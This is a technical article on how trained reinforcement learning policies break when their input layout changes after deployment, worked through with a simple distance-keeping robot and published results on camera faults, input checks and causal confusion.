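# Reinforcement learning policies when their observation space changes after deployment

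## What an observation space is and why it changes after deployment

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, which the field calls an agent, acts in some environment: a warehouse floor, a video game, a stock exchange. At every step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, give the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the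 sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Many training methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. The training procedure uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The finished policy runs without the critic, but resuming training requires both, and both depend on the same list of inputs.

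Textbooks often assume that the policy sees the state directly, but a real robot gets only sensor readings. If those readings leave out something that matters, the environment is partially observable, and the formal model adds a function that produces an observation o from the state s. The agent then has to infer what it can about the state from the history of its observations. Khetarpal and colleagues mention this function but reason mostly about true states, because they consider the extension to partial observability straightforward. That simplification is fair for most questions in the field, but it hides the problem here, because the function from state to observation itself changes after deployment.

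Leaving noise aside, one can write that function as o = E(s). E covers everything that sits between the world and the policy: the sensors, their drivers, and the code that selects, scales and orders the readings. Take a small robot that follows a person and should stay one metre behind. Its rangefinder measures a gap of 1.4 metres, and the code subtracts the desired metre, which leaves a distance error of 0.4. Another sensor supplies the closing speed, here the rate at which the gap changes, and it reads −0.2 metres per second because the gap is shrinking. So E(s) = (0.4, −0.2). The policy is about as small as a policy can be. It multiplies the distance error by a weight of 2 and the closing speed by a weight of 1, adds the results, and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

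action = tanh(2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2)) = tanh(0.6) ≈ 0.54

The robot drives forward at a little over half power, which is sensible for a robot that has fallen behind but is already catching up.

Training found the weights 2 and 1, but people designed the rest. They decided to measure in metres, to put the distance error before the closing speed, and to leave out the battery level, which is now 0.9 of full charge. The battery level is still part of the state s, and the robot will stop if it reaches zero. The ordered list "distance error, closing speed" is the robot's input layout, and its observation space is the set of all pairs of numbers that can fill that layout. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* that an observation space is specified by human developers and restricted by physical hardware, and can therefore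 change dramatically over time.

### Kinds of change

Suppose the engineers revise E while the robot, the person and the floor stay exactly as they were.

| Change to E | Observation before | Observation after |
|---|---|---|
| Add the battery level | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.2, 0.9) |
| Remove the closing speed | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.4) |
| Replace both sensors with a camera | (0.4, −0.2) | an image of several thousand pixels |
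| Reorder the inputs | (0.4, −0.2) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Rescale from metres to centimetres | (0.4, −0.2) | (40, −20) |

Actual changes are often less tidy than these. *Learning to Undo* (2026) simulates several. One rotates a running robot's readings for torso height and velocity by 45 degrees, so that each new number is a blend of old ones. Others switch some inputs from Cartesian to polar coordinates, or replace every reading with ten measurements that add up to the original. Another, in the cart-and-pole balancing task, replaces all the sensor readings with the difference between two consecutive 40 × 60 images.

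A sensor can also move. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) studies policies that steer a fluid flow using sensors at fixed points. It reports that a policy trained for one sensor arrangement typically performs poorly when the sensors shift even slightly, and that retraining for every arrangement can be costly or impractical. Moving the sensors changes E even though their number, type and units stay the same.

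To distinguish all of these from other changes that can disrupt a deployed policy, we can compare what happens before and after the change when the world is in the same state and the agent takes the same action. If only the observation differs, the observation function has changed. If the next state differs, say because a command of 0.54 produces less speed on worn tyres, the dynamics have changed. If the reward differs, say because the owner starts to penalise energy use, the goal has changed.

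The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes in rewards, in dynamics, in hidden regimes that come and go, and in the link between actions and their effects. It also covers how a change unfolds over time and what evidence of it reaches the agent. Both also matter for changes in inputs. For example, a battery sensor added in a software release is a single, known change, whereas a loose cable makes an input come and go, and the agent gets no notice of this unless another part of the system checks the connection.

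Noise and attacks make the value in a slot wrong without changing what the slot means. Noise may turn a distance error of 0.4 metres into 0.43, and an attacker may turn it into 0.1, but the slot still means "distance error in metres". The line between noise and rescaling is not perfectly sharp, since a rangefinder that drifts out of calibration produces errors that look a lot like rescaling. A workable rule is that noise varies from one reading to the next, while rescaling applies one fixed formula that an engineer who knew it could undo.

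Researchers have studied changes in the observation space far less than related problems. Sun and colleagues note that most work on transfer in reinforcement learning, the reuse of knowledge from an old task in a new one, keeps the states and actions the same and varies the dynamics or the reward. *Reward as Observation* (2026) makes a similar point about robotics, where the usual concern is that the simulator's physics differs from the real machine's. It instead studies the case where the dynamics are identical but the observation space is entirely different.

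### Where the changes come from

Sun and colleagues list three reasons an observation space changes after deployment. Game studios use reinforcement learning to train characters, whose inputs change when an update adds scenes, characters or obstacles. Robot owners replace hardware, for instance a lidar (a laser rangefinder) with a camera. An input may also contain sensitive data, such as inventory figures, that a later restriction makes unavailable. Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020), in *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, add a case from finance, in which a trading agent reads statistical indicators while analysts keep inventing new ones and the trading community stops believing in old ones. Retraining an agent from scratch after each change would waste computing power, data and developers' work.

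These scenarios are plausible, but they serve as motivation in the papers, which do not document particular events. The same is mostly true of sensor wear. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) considers sensors with limited lifespans, whose readings disappear from the data when the sensors are replaced. It assumes that the lifespans are known and that all the old sensors expire together. *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (2019) instead allows each sensor to expire at its own unpredictable time. Both papers study prediction from data streams, without an agent that takes actions.

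Self-driving cars provide a documented example of a hardware change. Waymo (2024) described the sixth generation of its self-driving system, which has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and an array of external microphones. According to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the total number of sensors fell by 42%. Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number of cameras to a new 17-megapixel imager, which covers the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would need. The upgrade therefore removed some inputs and replaced others with richer ones. The sensor counts don't show how much of the older driving software survived the switch, and they are not evidence about a reinforcement learning policy.

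The best numbers on how often input lists change come from advertising and recommendation. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta withdrew 275 input features from its production ranking models: 3 in 2024, 135 in 2025 and 137 in 2026. The paper's reasons for withdrawing features include obsolescence, redundancy, policy requirements and privacy. When engineers set 50 important features to zero all at once, online performance fell by 0.83% during the rollout, and the model needed 7 to 10 billion additional training samples to recover. Fading the same features out gradually reduced the loss to 0.37%. But those models train continuously on fresh data, so they could adapt while the features faded, which a frozen policy could not do.

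Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, explain why such lists grow. At Pinterest, a new feature needs only to improve some metric, while a removal must not worsen any, so features of little use tend to stay. To prune a search model, the team prepared nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 features for removal. All three looked harmless in offline tests and after retraining, but the largest failed in the live experiment, so the team removed 48 features, or 43.2% of the model's inputs. Removing inputs from a deployed policy could likewise cause harm that offline checks miss.

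Meta's and Pinterest's models learn from recorded examples and do not choose actions by trial and error. In reinforcement learning itself, most published cases of a changed observation space are simulated. *Reward as Observation* runs its policies on a simulated mobile robot that moves through photorealistic reconstructions of real buildings. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a partial exception because its developers changed its inputs repeatedly, though during training and not after release.

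In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a physical test of sensor failure, a robot arm with one camera on the scene and another on its wrist places a black block in a bowl. The experimenters black out one of the images, or freeze it on an old frame, for the whole attempt. They ran ten trials for each of two policies under each of five conditions, 100 in all. The policies had learned by imitating 100 human demonstrations, and the faults were deliberate, so this is still not a record of a failure in service. The test does show, as the table above does not, that a dead camera keeps its slot in the layout. The policy still receives an image of the right size, and the network runs without an error even though the information is gone.

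Robot software is rarely designed to handle either event. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) observes that imitation-learning methods for robots tacitly assume that every sensor stays available and intact throughout deployment. *RAPID* (2026), which presents a robot platform with sensors that users can plug in and unplug while it runs, finds the same assumption in the surrounding software, which is written for a fixed set of sensors and fails ungracefully if one is missing.

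### Would a policy that keeps learning solve the problem?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that the best agents never stop learning in "measurable" deployment, where the best policy is out of practical reach but a trustworthy reward signal still arrives after release. They object to what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, wait for its performance to decay and then retrain it.

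A deployed agent can face conditions that differ from those in training for four reasons. Its own actions change the environment, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Seasons, wear or new regulations change the environment's dynamics. People revise the agent's goals. Because training is finite, the agent also meets situations that training did not include.

The evidence includes two commercial systems and a toy experiment. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, collects feedback and updates its policy in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. With this method, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders learns from its matches as they happen, and it brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. In the toy experiment, the joint of a simulated pendulum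 slowly rusts. Policies frozen early later apply too little force to swing the pendulum up, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

Behdin and colleagues respond to several objections to learning after deployment. Companies already retrain their models, but the researchers point out that people then decide when and how the policy changes, when the agent could do so itself. They argue that broad offline training gives an agent a good start, but that how well it generalises is limited by the conditions the training covered. They grant that some deployments need no further learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game, but warn that even a factory arm repeating one motion drifts as its joints wear.

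The safety objection is harder to answer. Engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively before release, but not one that updates itself. Behdin and colleagues respond that a fixed policy either degrades or requires human intervention, and that both carry risks. That is true, but it does not show that a self-updating policy is less risky. Lyft's team wrote that such an algorithm is difficult to trust, and ran extensive live experiments before the global launch.

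A degrading sensor may produce misleading observations, which can corrupt whatever the agent learns from them. Behdin and colleagues accept this limit and confine their thesis to reliable feedback.

None of the four sources of change is a change to the list of inputs. In the paper's formal model, the environment draws every observation from one observation space, which stays the same for the agent's whole life. With the rusting pendulum, for example, the agent reads the same three numbers throughout and only the physics changes. An agent that never stops learning can keep adjusting the weights it has, but if somebody adds a battery sensor, ordinary learning does not create a weight for it.

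### The input list as something that varies

Bonnici and colleagues developed their formal model to address this gap. They treat everything an agent receives or produces as a stream, a value that changes over time. Each bundle of streams has a signature, which specifies how many values it contains and the type of each. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the signature and lets only the values vary, but Bonnici and colleagues treat the signature as a stream too, and call the resulting problem protean learning.

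Their example is also a robot that follows its user. At time 0.9 its input signature is "an angle, a non-negative number", and the values are 0.2 radians for the direction of the user and 15 centimetres per second for ground speed. Then the front camera breaks and somebody plugs in a battery sensor. At time 1.1 the signature is "a non-negative number, a whole number from 1 to 5", and the values are 31 centimetres per second and a battery level of 4. The robot still receives two numbers, so a program that checked only the length of the list would not detect the change. But ground speed has moved from second place to first, and the direction of the user, which the task depends on, is missing.

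In the model, the environment, not the agent, determines which inputs exist, and an agent defined for the old signature is undefined under the new one. Bonnici and colleagues offer two ways to fit this into standard theory. The first is to let the state space vary with time, in which case someone has to redefine the agent at every change. The second is to keep a single large space in which each state consists of the signature and the values, so that the policy reads the list of available inputs along with their values.

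*RAPID* implements something close to the latter option. Its device driver keeps a record of which sensors are present, updates it from USB connect and disconnect events, and passes it to the application. The application can then distinguish a sensor that reads zero from one that is not there. Without such a record, a program has to guess from missing data which sensors are present.

Protean learning is still underdeveloped as a theory. Bonnici and colleagues call their formalism unconventional and admit that it lacks the usual probabilistic treatment. Their experiment used synthetic data with known correct answers, a much easier setting than full reinforcement learning. But their model exactly describes an event that other formalisms leave out. When the distance-keeping robot gets its battery sensor, the signature of its inputs grows from two real numbers to two real numbers and a fraction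 between 0 and 1. The observation becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0.9), but the policy still has only two weights, 2 and 1.

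## How added, removed or moved inputs break a trained policy

The robot's program cannot multiply three inputs by two weights, so it stops with an error about mismatched shapes. Larger networks fail in the same way, because their first layer stores its weights in a matrix with one column for each input. This failure is mild because it happens before the robot moves and the error message points to the cause.

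The consequences are worse when someone gets the program running again without restoring the meaning of each input slot, or when a change keeps the number of inputs the same and no error appears. The policy then computes a normal-looking action from the wrong numbers. We can see how this happens by following an observation from the sensors to the motors and back.

### From the sensor to the action

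Many systems place a normaliser between the sensors and the network. It subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both estimated during training, so that all inputs have a similar scale. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) uses one in the policy that got a humanoid robot to perform a Japanese festival dance.

Each mean and standard deviation used for normalization belongs to one input slot. If two inputs swap slots but their statistics don't, each reading is normalized with the other's mean and standard deviation. A switch from metres to centimetres does no harm if engineers recompute the statistics, because the mean and standard deviation also grow by a factor of 100, so the normalized input stays the same. If they keep the old statistics, the normalized input is roughly a hundred times too large.

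A new input has no recorded mean or standard deviation. Software often starts them at 0 and 1, which leaves the raw reading unchanged. Statistics from too short a recording can be worse. If the battery charge stayed close to 0.9 during data collection, its standard deviation might be 0.01, and a later reading of 0.5 would become (0.5 − 0.9) / 0.01 = −40. Some normalisers clip such values at a fixed limit, which limits the harm, but the policy then receives the same number for almost any charge.

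When a sensor dies, some piece of code still has to fill its slot. Zero is a common choice, and its effect depends on where the zero enters. Suppose the robot's rangefinder fails and its driver reports a gap of 0 metres. The code subtracts the desired metre, and the policy receives a distance error of −1, as if the person were touching the robot:

action = tanh(2 × (−1) + 1 × (−0.2)) = tanh(−2.2) ≈ −0.98

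The robot reverses at nearly full power. If the code puts the zero directly into the distance-error slot, the action is tanh(−0.2) ≈ −0.20, and the robot brakes gently. The effect of an error code such as −999 is harder to predict in a larger network, because training never included that value and so never constrained the response to it.

Replacing an input with a normal-looking value can also reduce a policy's performance. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) studies robot arms with deteriorating motors, whose controller reads each motor's temperature, current and voltage. The experimenters replaced some of these readings with nominal values, such as 30 °C, without changing the deterioration. They did not retrain the policies. Average performance over ten combinations of policy and task fell by 4.0 points when they replaced current and voltage,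 and by 13.7 points when they replaced only temperature.

After the normaliser, the observation meets the first weights. An engineer who cures the robot's shape error by adding a third weight has to give it some value. A random 0.5 produces

action = tanh(2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.9) = tanh(1.05) ≈ 0.78

where the correct action was 0.54. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in OpenAI Five, which read about 16,000 values at each step. Random new weights send noise into the rest of the network, which makes it play badly and, once training continues, causes large corrections that destroy what it had learned. Starting the new weights at zero avoids this.

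Another engineer might put the battery first in the list, while a buffer with room for two numbers cuts off the last one. The weight meant for distance then multiplies the battery level, and the weight meant for closing speed multiplies the distance error:

action = tanh(2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4) = tanh(2.2) ≈ 0.98

Changes that keep the number of inputs the same pass the shape check without any such mistake. Replacing the closing speed with zero gives an action of tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.66. Swapping the two inputs gives tanh(2 × (−0.2) + 0.4) = tanh(0) = 0. Sending the distance error in centimetres gives tanh(2 × 40 − 0.2) = tanh(79.8), which is effectively 1, so the action is saturated. Even an error of one centimetre now produces about 96% of full power, forwards or backwards, so the robot can no longer make small corrections. Berner and colleagues mention a subtler case in which a categorical value changes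 meaning, as when a code number comes to stand for a different item in the game.

Many policies also have a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step and reads at the next. In OpenAI Five, the recurrent part of the network held 84% of the parameters. A wrong input can continue to affect this memory after the fault that caused it is fixed. Suppose our robot kept a running average of the distance error, weighting the old average at 90% and the newest reading at 10%. A single reading of 40 instead of the correct 0.4 would raise the average by about 4, and it would take 22 correct readings for the excess to fall below 0.4. An operator who reconnects a loose cable should therefore also reset the memory.

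### How an error grows

An action also determines what the policy receives next. Suppose the person stands still, full power accelerates the robot at one metre per second squared, and there is no friction. As before, the robot starts 1.4 metres away and approaches at 0.2 metres per second.

| What the policy receives | First action | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | 0.54 | Settles one metre away |
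| Battery added, random weight of 0.5 | 0.78 | Settles about 0.78 metres away |
| Battery first, closing speed cut off | 0.98 | Drives into the person |
| Zero in place of closing speed | 0.66 | Swings between about 0.57 and 1.43 metres without settling |
| The two inputs swapped | 0.00 | Settles one metre away |
| Distance error in centimetres | 1.00 | Swings back and forth at nearly full power |

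The size of the first error poorly predicts the outcome. Losing the closing speed changes the first action by only 0.12, but the robot no longer brakes as it approaches, so it repeatedly overshoots. Swapping the inputs changes the first action by 0.54 but does no lasting harm, only because these particular weights happen to work in either order.

The random battery weight adds a constant push forward. The robot compensates by standing about 22 centimetres too close, and the gap slowly returns towards one metre as the battery drains. When the battery level replaces the distance error, the robot cannot compensate this way, because the level stays high wherever it goes. The policy still commands 0.66 forward on contact.

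Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, has a well-known bound on this kind of growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

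J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the copy has a chance ε of making a mistake. A mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states, where it may incur the full penalty on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The extra penalty is therefore at most T²ε. With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand decisions, it can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. The bound is tight, meaning that the penalty does grow quadratically in some problems.

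The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action, followed by correct behaviour, never adds more than u to the total cost, and ε is measured in the states the copy itself visits, then the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, this bound is 0.1.

The argument also applies to a changed observation space if the old policy with its proper inputs is treated as the expert and the same policy with the changed inputs as the copy. However, the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. It counts any difference in action as a complete mistake, even when a robot outputs 0.55 instead of 0.54. A permanent layout fault also affects every step. In such cases ε is close to 1, and T²ε exceeds the worst cost the task allows. The result is most useful for policies that choose among a few discrete actions and for faults that rarely change the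 choice.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* shows errors growing in simulated robot arms whose wrist camera froze at the start of a task. For the first 20 steps, the arm's movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, so the commands were no longer consistently related to the correct ones.

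### What breaks when training resumes

Some damage appears only when engineers resume training. The critic may have different inputs from the policy. Shehata's dancing policy receives 160 inputs, while its critic receives 286, including privileged information. A change to one of the critic's additional inputs would not affect the deployed robot but would disrupt its next round of training. If the critic predicts a return of 5 where the policy ordinarily earns 10, every action looks better than predicted, and training reinforces the policy's mistakes along with its successes.

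Many algorithms also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Entries recorded before the battery level was added as an input don't contain it. If engineers fill the gap with zeros, those entries show the robot running normally on an empty battery, and the critic learns that an empty battery has no consequences.

Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), keeps running averages of the past corrections to each weight, and these no longer fit when the set of weights changes. The OpenAI Five team set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours after each change, so that the averages could adjust before any weight moved. The system also played 20% of its games against older versions of itself. The team had to convert all of those versions too, and an imperfect conversion would have left them permanently weaker.

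Training logs can make a healthy policy look broken just after a restart. When Shehata resumed training, the reported reward stayed near zero for twenty iterations and then suddenly recovered. The software was averaging reward over the last 100 completed episodes. A successful episode lasted 500 steps and each iteration covered only 24, so at first the only completed episodes were those that had failed immediately. An engineer who had just edited the input list could easily blame the edit. Some real harm, however, persists even after thorough retraining.

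### Measured drops

Most of the recent measurements come from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, but their actions affect their next observations, as in reinforcement learning.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on disturbed versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Changing the position, angle or field of view of the external camera reduced success rates by 19 to 91 percentage points. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while π0-fast, the least affected model, fell from 85.5% to 66.4%. RIPT-VLA, which had received further training by reinforcement learning, still fell from 97.5% to 58.3%. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably. With the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in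 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version that had only the external view.

Models from 2026 still have the problem, to very different degrees. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 65.67% of those with a changed camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8% across all disturbances, the best in its comparison, but only 60.9% with a changed camera, 14.9 points below the best competitor. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) falls by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

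These tests move the camera before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changes in the middle of a task, using 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. Both attempts in a pair repeat the same actions until the arm nears an object. Then one continues normally and the other undergoes a single event, such as a shifted camera, a noisy sensor or a relocated target. All fourteen policies did worse after the events, by 11.0 to 25.7 points on average and by 13.3 to 49.7 points when the event affected the observations. Giving the policies more frequent observations did not close the gap.

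The average drop can make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, 11.0, but it completed only 26.1% of the tasks without an event, and the events turned more than half of those successes into failures.

Losing a camera often lowers a policy's success more than moving one, and the size of the drop depends heavily on which camera fails. When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

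*Blackout vs. Freeze* compares how black and frozen camera images affect two models, π0.5 and GR00T, with 450 simulated attempts per condition. Both models succeed in most attempts when their cameras work.

| Camera fault from the start | π0.5 and GR00T success |
|---|---|
| External camera black | 28.9% and 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% and 12.2% |
| External camera frozen | 5.8% to 9.3% |
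| Wrist camera frozen | 0% to 3.6% |

Frozen images also led to rougher behaviour. In one set of tasks, π0.5 displaced other objects in 5.3% of attempts when the wrist camera's image was black and in 42.7% when it was frozen. This is plausibly because a frozen image still looks like a valid scene, so the arm keeps moving to correct an error that never shrinks in the image.

On the physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with the external camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm unintentionally touched other objects. A version of the policy without joint readings failed every trial with a faulty external camera, so the original policy had been using those readings to make up for much of the missing image. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulations.

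In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) hid one reading at a time from reinforcement learning agents controlling simulated walking robots, setting it to zero and flagging it to the agent as missing. Although the agents had trained with randomly hidden inputs, losing the most important input was catastrophic for Ant, a four-legged robot with 105 inputs. This failure would barely change an average over all possible missing inputs, because each input contributes less than 1% to it.

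A policy can also lose an input with almost no drop in performance if it was not using that input. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks, because the model had been relying on the images alone.

All of these experiments change the content of the inputs but keep their layout. Reports of performance drops from inserting or reordering an unadapted policy's inputs are much harder to find in the literature, partly because a policy with the wrong number of inputs cannot run until somebody adapts it. OpenAI Five went through many real layout changes, but its developers converted the network each time and report no score for an unconverted one. The evidence that layout faults are harmful therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic, which is simple enough to trust but doesn't show how large the harm typically is in a big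 network.

### Detecting a silent change

The easiest protection to add is a schema, a file stored with the policy that lists every input's name, position, unit, range and normalisation statistics. At startup the program compares this file with what the live system provides. This check detects added, removed and reordered inputs and declared changes of unit, but it cannot detect a sensor that sends centimetres labelled as "metres", a camera knocked out of position, or an image that has gone black.

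Common libraries check less than this. Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, requires each environment to declare the shape, number type and limits of its observations, and its checker tests whether the first observations fit. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of training algorithms, rejects observations of the wrong shape. It also compares the declared observation spaces when a user loads a saved policy with a new environment. But many environments declare unlimited ranges, so two swapped numbers or a change of units can pass every test. Stable-Baselines3 saves normalisation statistics separately from the policy, so a user can load one and forget the other.

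A policy file can load without errors and still contain wrong values. One of Shehata's exported policies worked very well in simulation but made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The network was correct, but the training software had written wrong robot settings into the file in a valid format. Shehata then built an automatic check that finds such values from the file alone, and another that catches files with no settings. This fault did not involve the input layout, but a file with the wrong input order or an outdated mean could also load without errors.

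Engineers can also test relations that must hold between inputs. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) does this for Reacher, a simulated arm whose joint angles determine where its fingertip must be. The test showed that the simulator reads the angles and the fingertip position at slightly different moments. The difference is far too small to affect results, and it had not shown up in a single overall score.

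On our robot, a closing speed of −0.2 metres per second should reduce the distance error from 0.4 to 0.38 metres in a tenth of a second. If the distance arrives in centimetres, it falls from 40 to 38, which implies a speed of −20, and the mismatch with the reported −0.2 reveals the fault. The test misses the fault if both inputs switch to centimetres, because they remain consistent. It also can't check the battery level, which has no fixed relation to the other two inputs.

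A more direct test is to replay recorded states through the old and new versions of the input code and compare the resulting actions. If the inputs were only reordered or converted to different units, any difference in the actions means the conversion is wrong. The recordings must contain enough information for engineers to reconstruct both versions of the observation, which is difficult if the new sensor did not exist when they were made. The test also compares actions one step at a time, so the swapped inputs would appear to be a much larger fault than the missing closing speed, and a frozen camera would produce almost no difference in the first 20 steps.

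Monitors that run during deployment check for observations or internal activity unlike those seen in training, or for signs that the task is failing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains such monitors on a policy's internal activity. A monitor's score is the probability that it gives a failed attempt a higher alarm value than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was 1.00 on one group of simulated tasks and 0.84 on a physical robot, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 1.00 for the robot.

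The study attributes the difference to how much of each failure the data contained. In simulation, about two thirds of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure began. On the physical robot the share was 9% to 14%, because the operator stopped failing attempts early. The monitors therefore depend heavily on frames from a failure already under way, which is late for a robot driving towards a person.

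They may also miss faults when the task still counts as a success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as a return below a chosen threshold. A robot that stands 0.78 metres from its user might keep its return above that threshold indefinitely.

Monitors that check only for unusual observations can fail in a different way, by missing swapped inputs. When the robot's two inputs are swapped, the policy receives (−0.2, 0.4). It still interprets these values in their original order, as meaning that the robot is 20 centimetres too close to its user and the gap is widening. That situation probably occurred many times in training.

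## Why extra inputs can make a retrained policy worse

Suppose the engineers avoid all of these faults. They add the battery level as a third input, normalise it correctly, and retrain the policy and the critic. It seems that the new policy can't be worse than the old one. Every policy that reads two inputs has an exact copy among the policies that read three, namely the one that gives the third input a weight of zero. Therefore

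best return with three inputs ≥ best return with two inputs

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, while engineers deploy the policy that training finds. Applying it to trained policies requires assuming that the optimiser finds the policy that scores best on the training data, that the data is plentiful and varied enough for this policy to also be the best one in use, and that the task stays the same.

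Extra inputs can make a retrained policy worse because a training set covers only some combinations of inputs, and a new input gives the policy more ways to succeed on those combinations and fail on others. This can happen even when the optimiser works well and the task stays the same, as it usually does after a sensor upgrade. In many of the experiments below, the policies fitted their training data almost perfectly.

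### More inputs, same data

Even an input of pure noise has a price. *Where to Intervene* (2025), which is about removing useless actions from an agent's choices, cites a bound that applies just as well to useless inputs. The error of an estimated policy or value is at most of the order of

n^(−β/(β+d))

where n is the number of training samples, d is the number of inputs, and β measures how smooth the function is that the network has to learn. Take β = 2 and 10,000 samples. With two inputs the expression equals 0.01. With three it equals 0.025, and it takes 100,000 samples to bring it back to 0.01. This is an upper bound with an unknown constant in front, so it doesn't predict that a battery sensor makes training ten times as expensive. A network that soon learns to ignore the battery pays much less.

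With enough noise, learning can fail altogether. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to learn a decent policy when 90% of the input features were added noise. The paper proposes a sparsely connected network that rearranges its connections during training so that useful inputs end up with more of them. Sensor upgrades rarely add that much noise, and informative inputs have caused the most trouble.

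### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns by copying a human driver. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's behaviour very well. On the road, the light comes on only once the car is braking, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

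If a good rule and a bad rule fit the data equally well, training can produce either. *CIVIL* (2025) shows this for linear policies, using a robot that must grasp a cup next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the right of the cup. The robot can locate the cup directly, subtract 10 centimetres from the bowl's position, or average the two estimates, and each method works in every demonstration. If someone then puts the bowl 20 centimetres to the right, the bowl method misses the cup by 10 centimetres and the average misses by 5. Ten thousand more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place would not have prevented this. The argument strictly applies only when the inputs determine each other exactly. If the correlation is looser, there is one best fit, but a small data set gives a poor estimate of it.

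Our distance-keeping robot develops the same weakness if its engineers add the previous action as an input and retrain it to copy an expert. In our example, the correct action is 0.54 now and 0.46 a tenth of a second later, so a policy that repeats its previous action is nearly right throughout the recordings. Once that policy controls the robot, it keeps commanding 0.54, and the robot hits the person in just under two seconds. If the previous action starts at 0, the robot never moves.

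De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a weak car that must climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. Some imitators received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The others received random noise in its place in MountainCar and Hopper, and the plain image in the games. All of them predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In MountainCar and Hopper both groups had the same number of inputs, so a larger search cannot explain the difference.

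The paper graphs those results but also reproduces numbers from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. One policy received overhead images, and the other received both the images and the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
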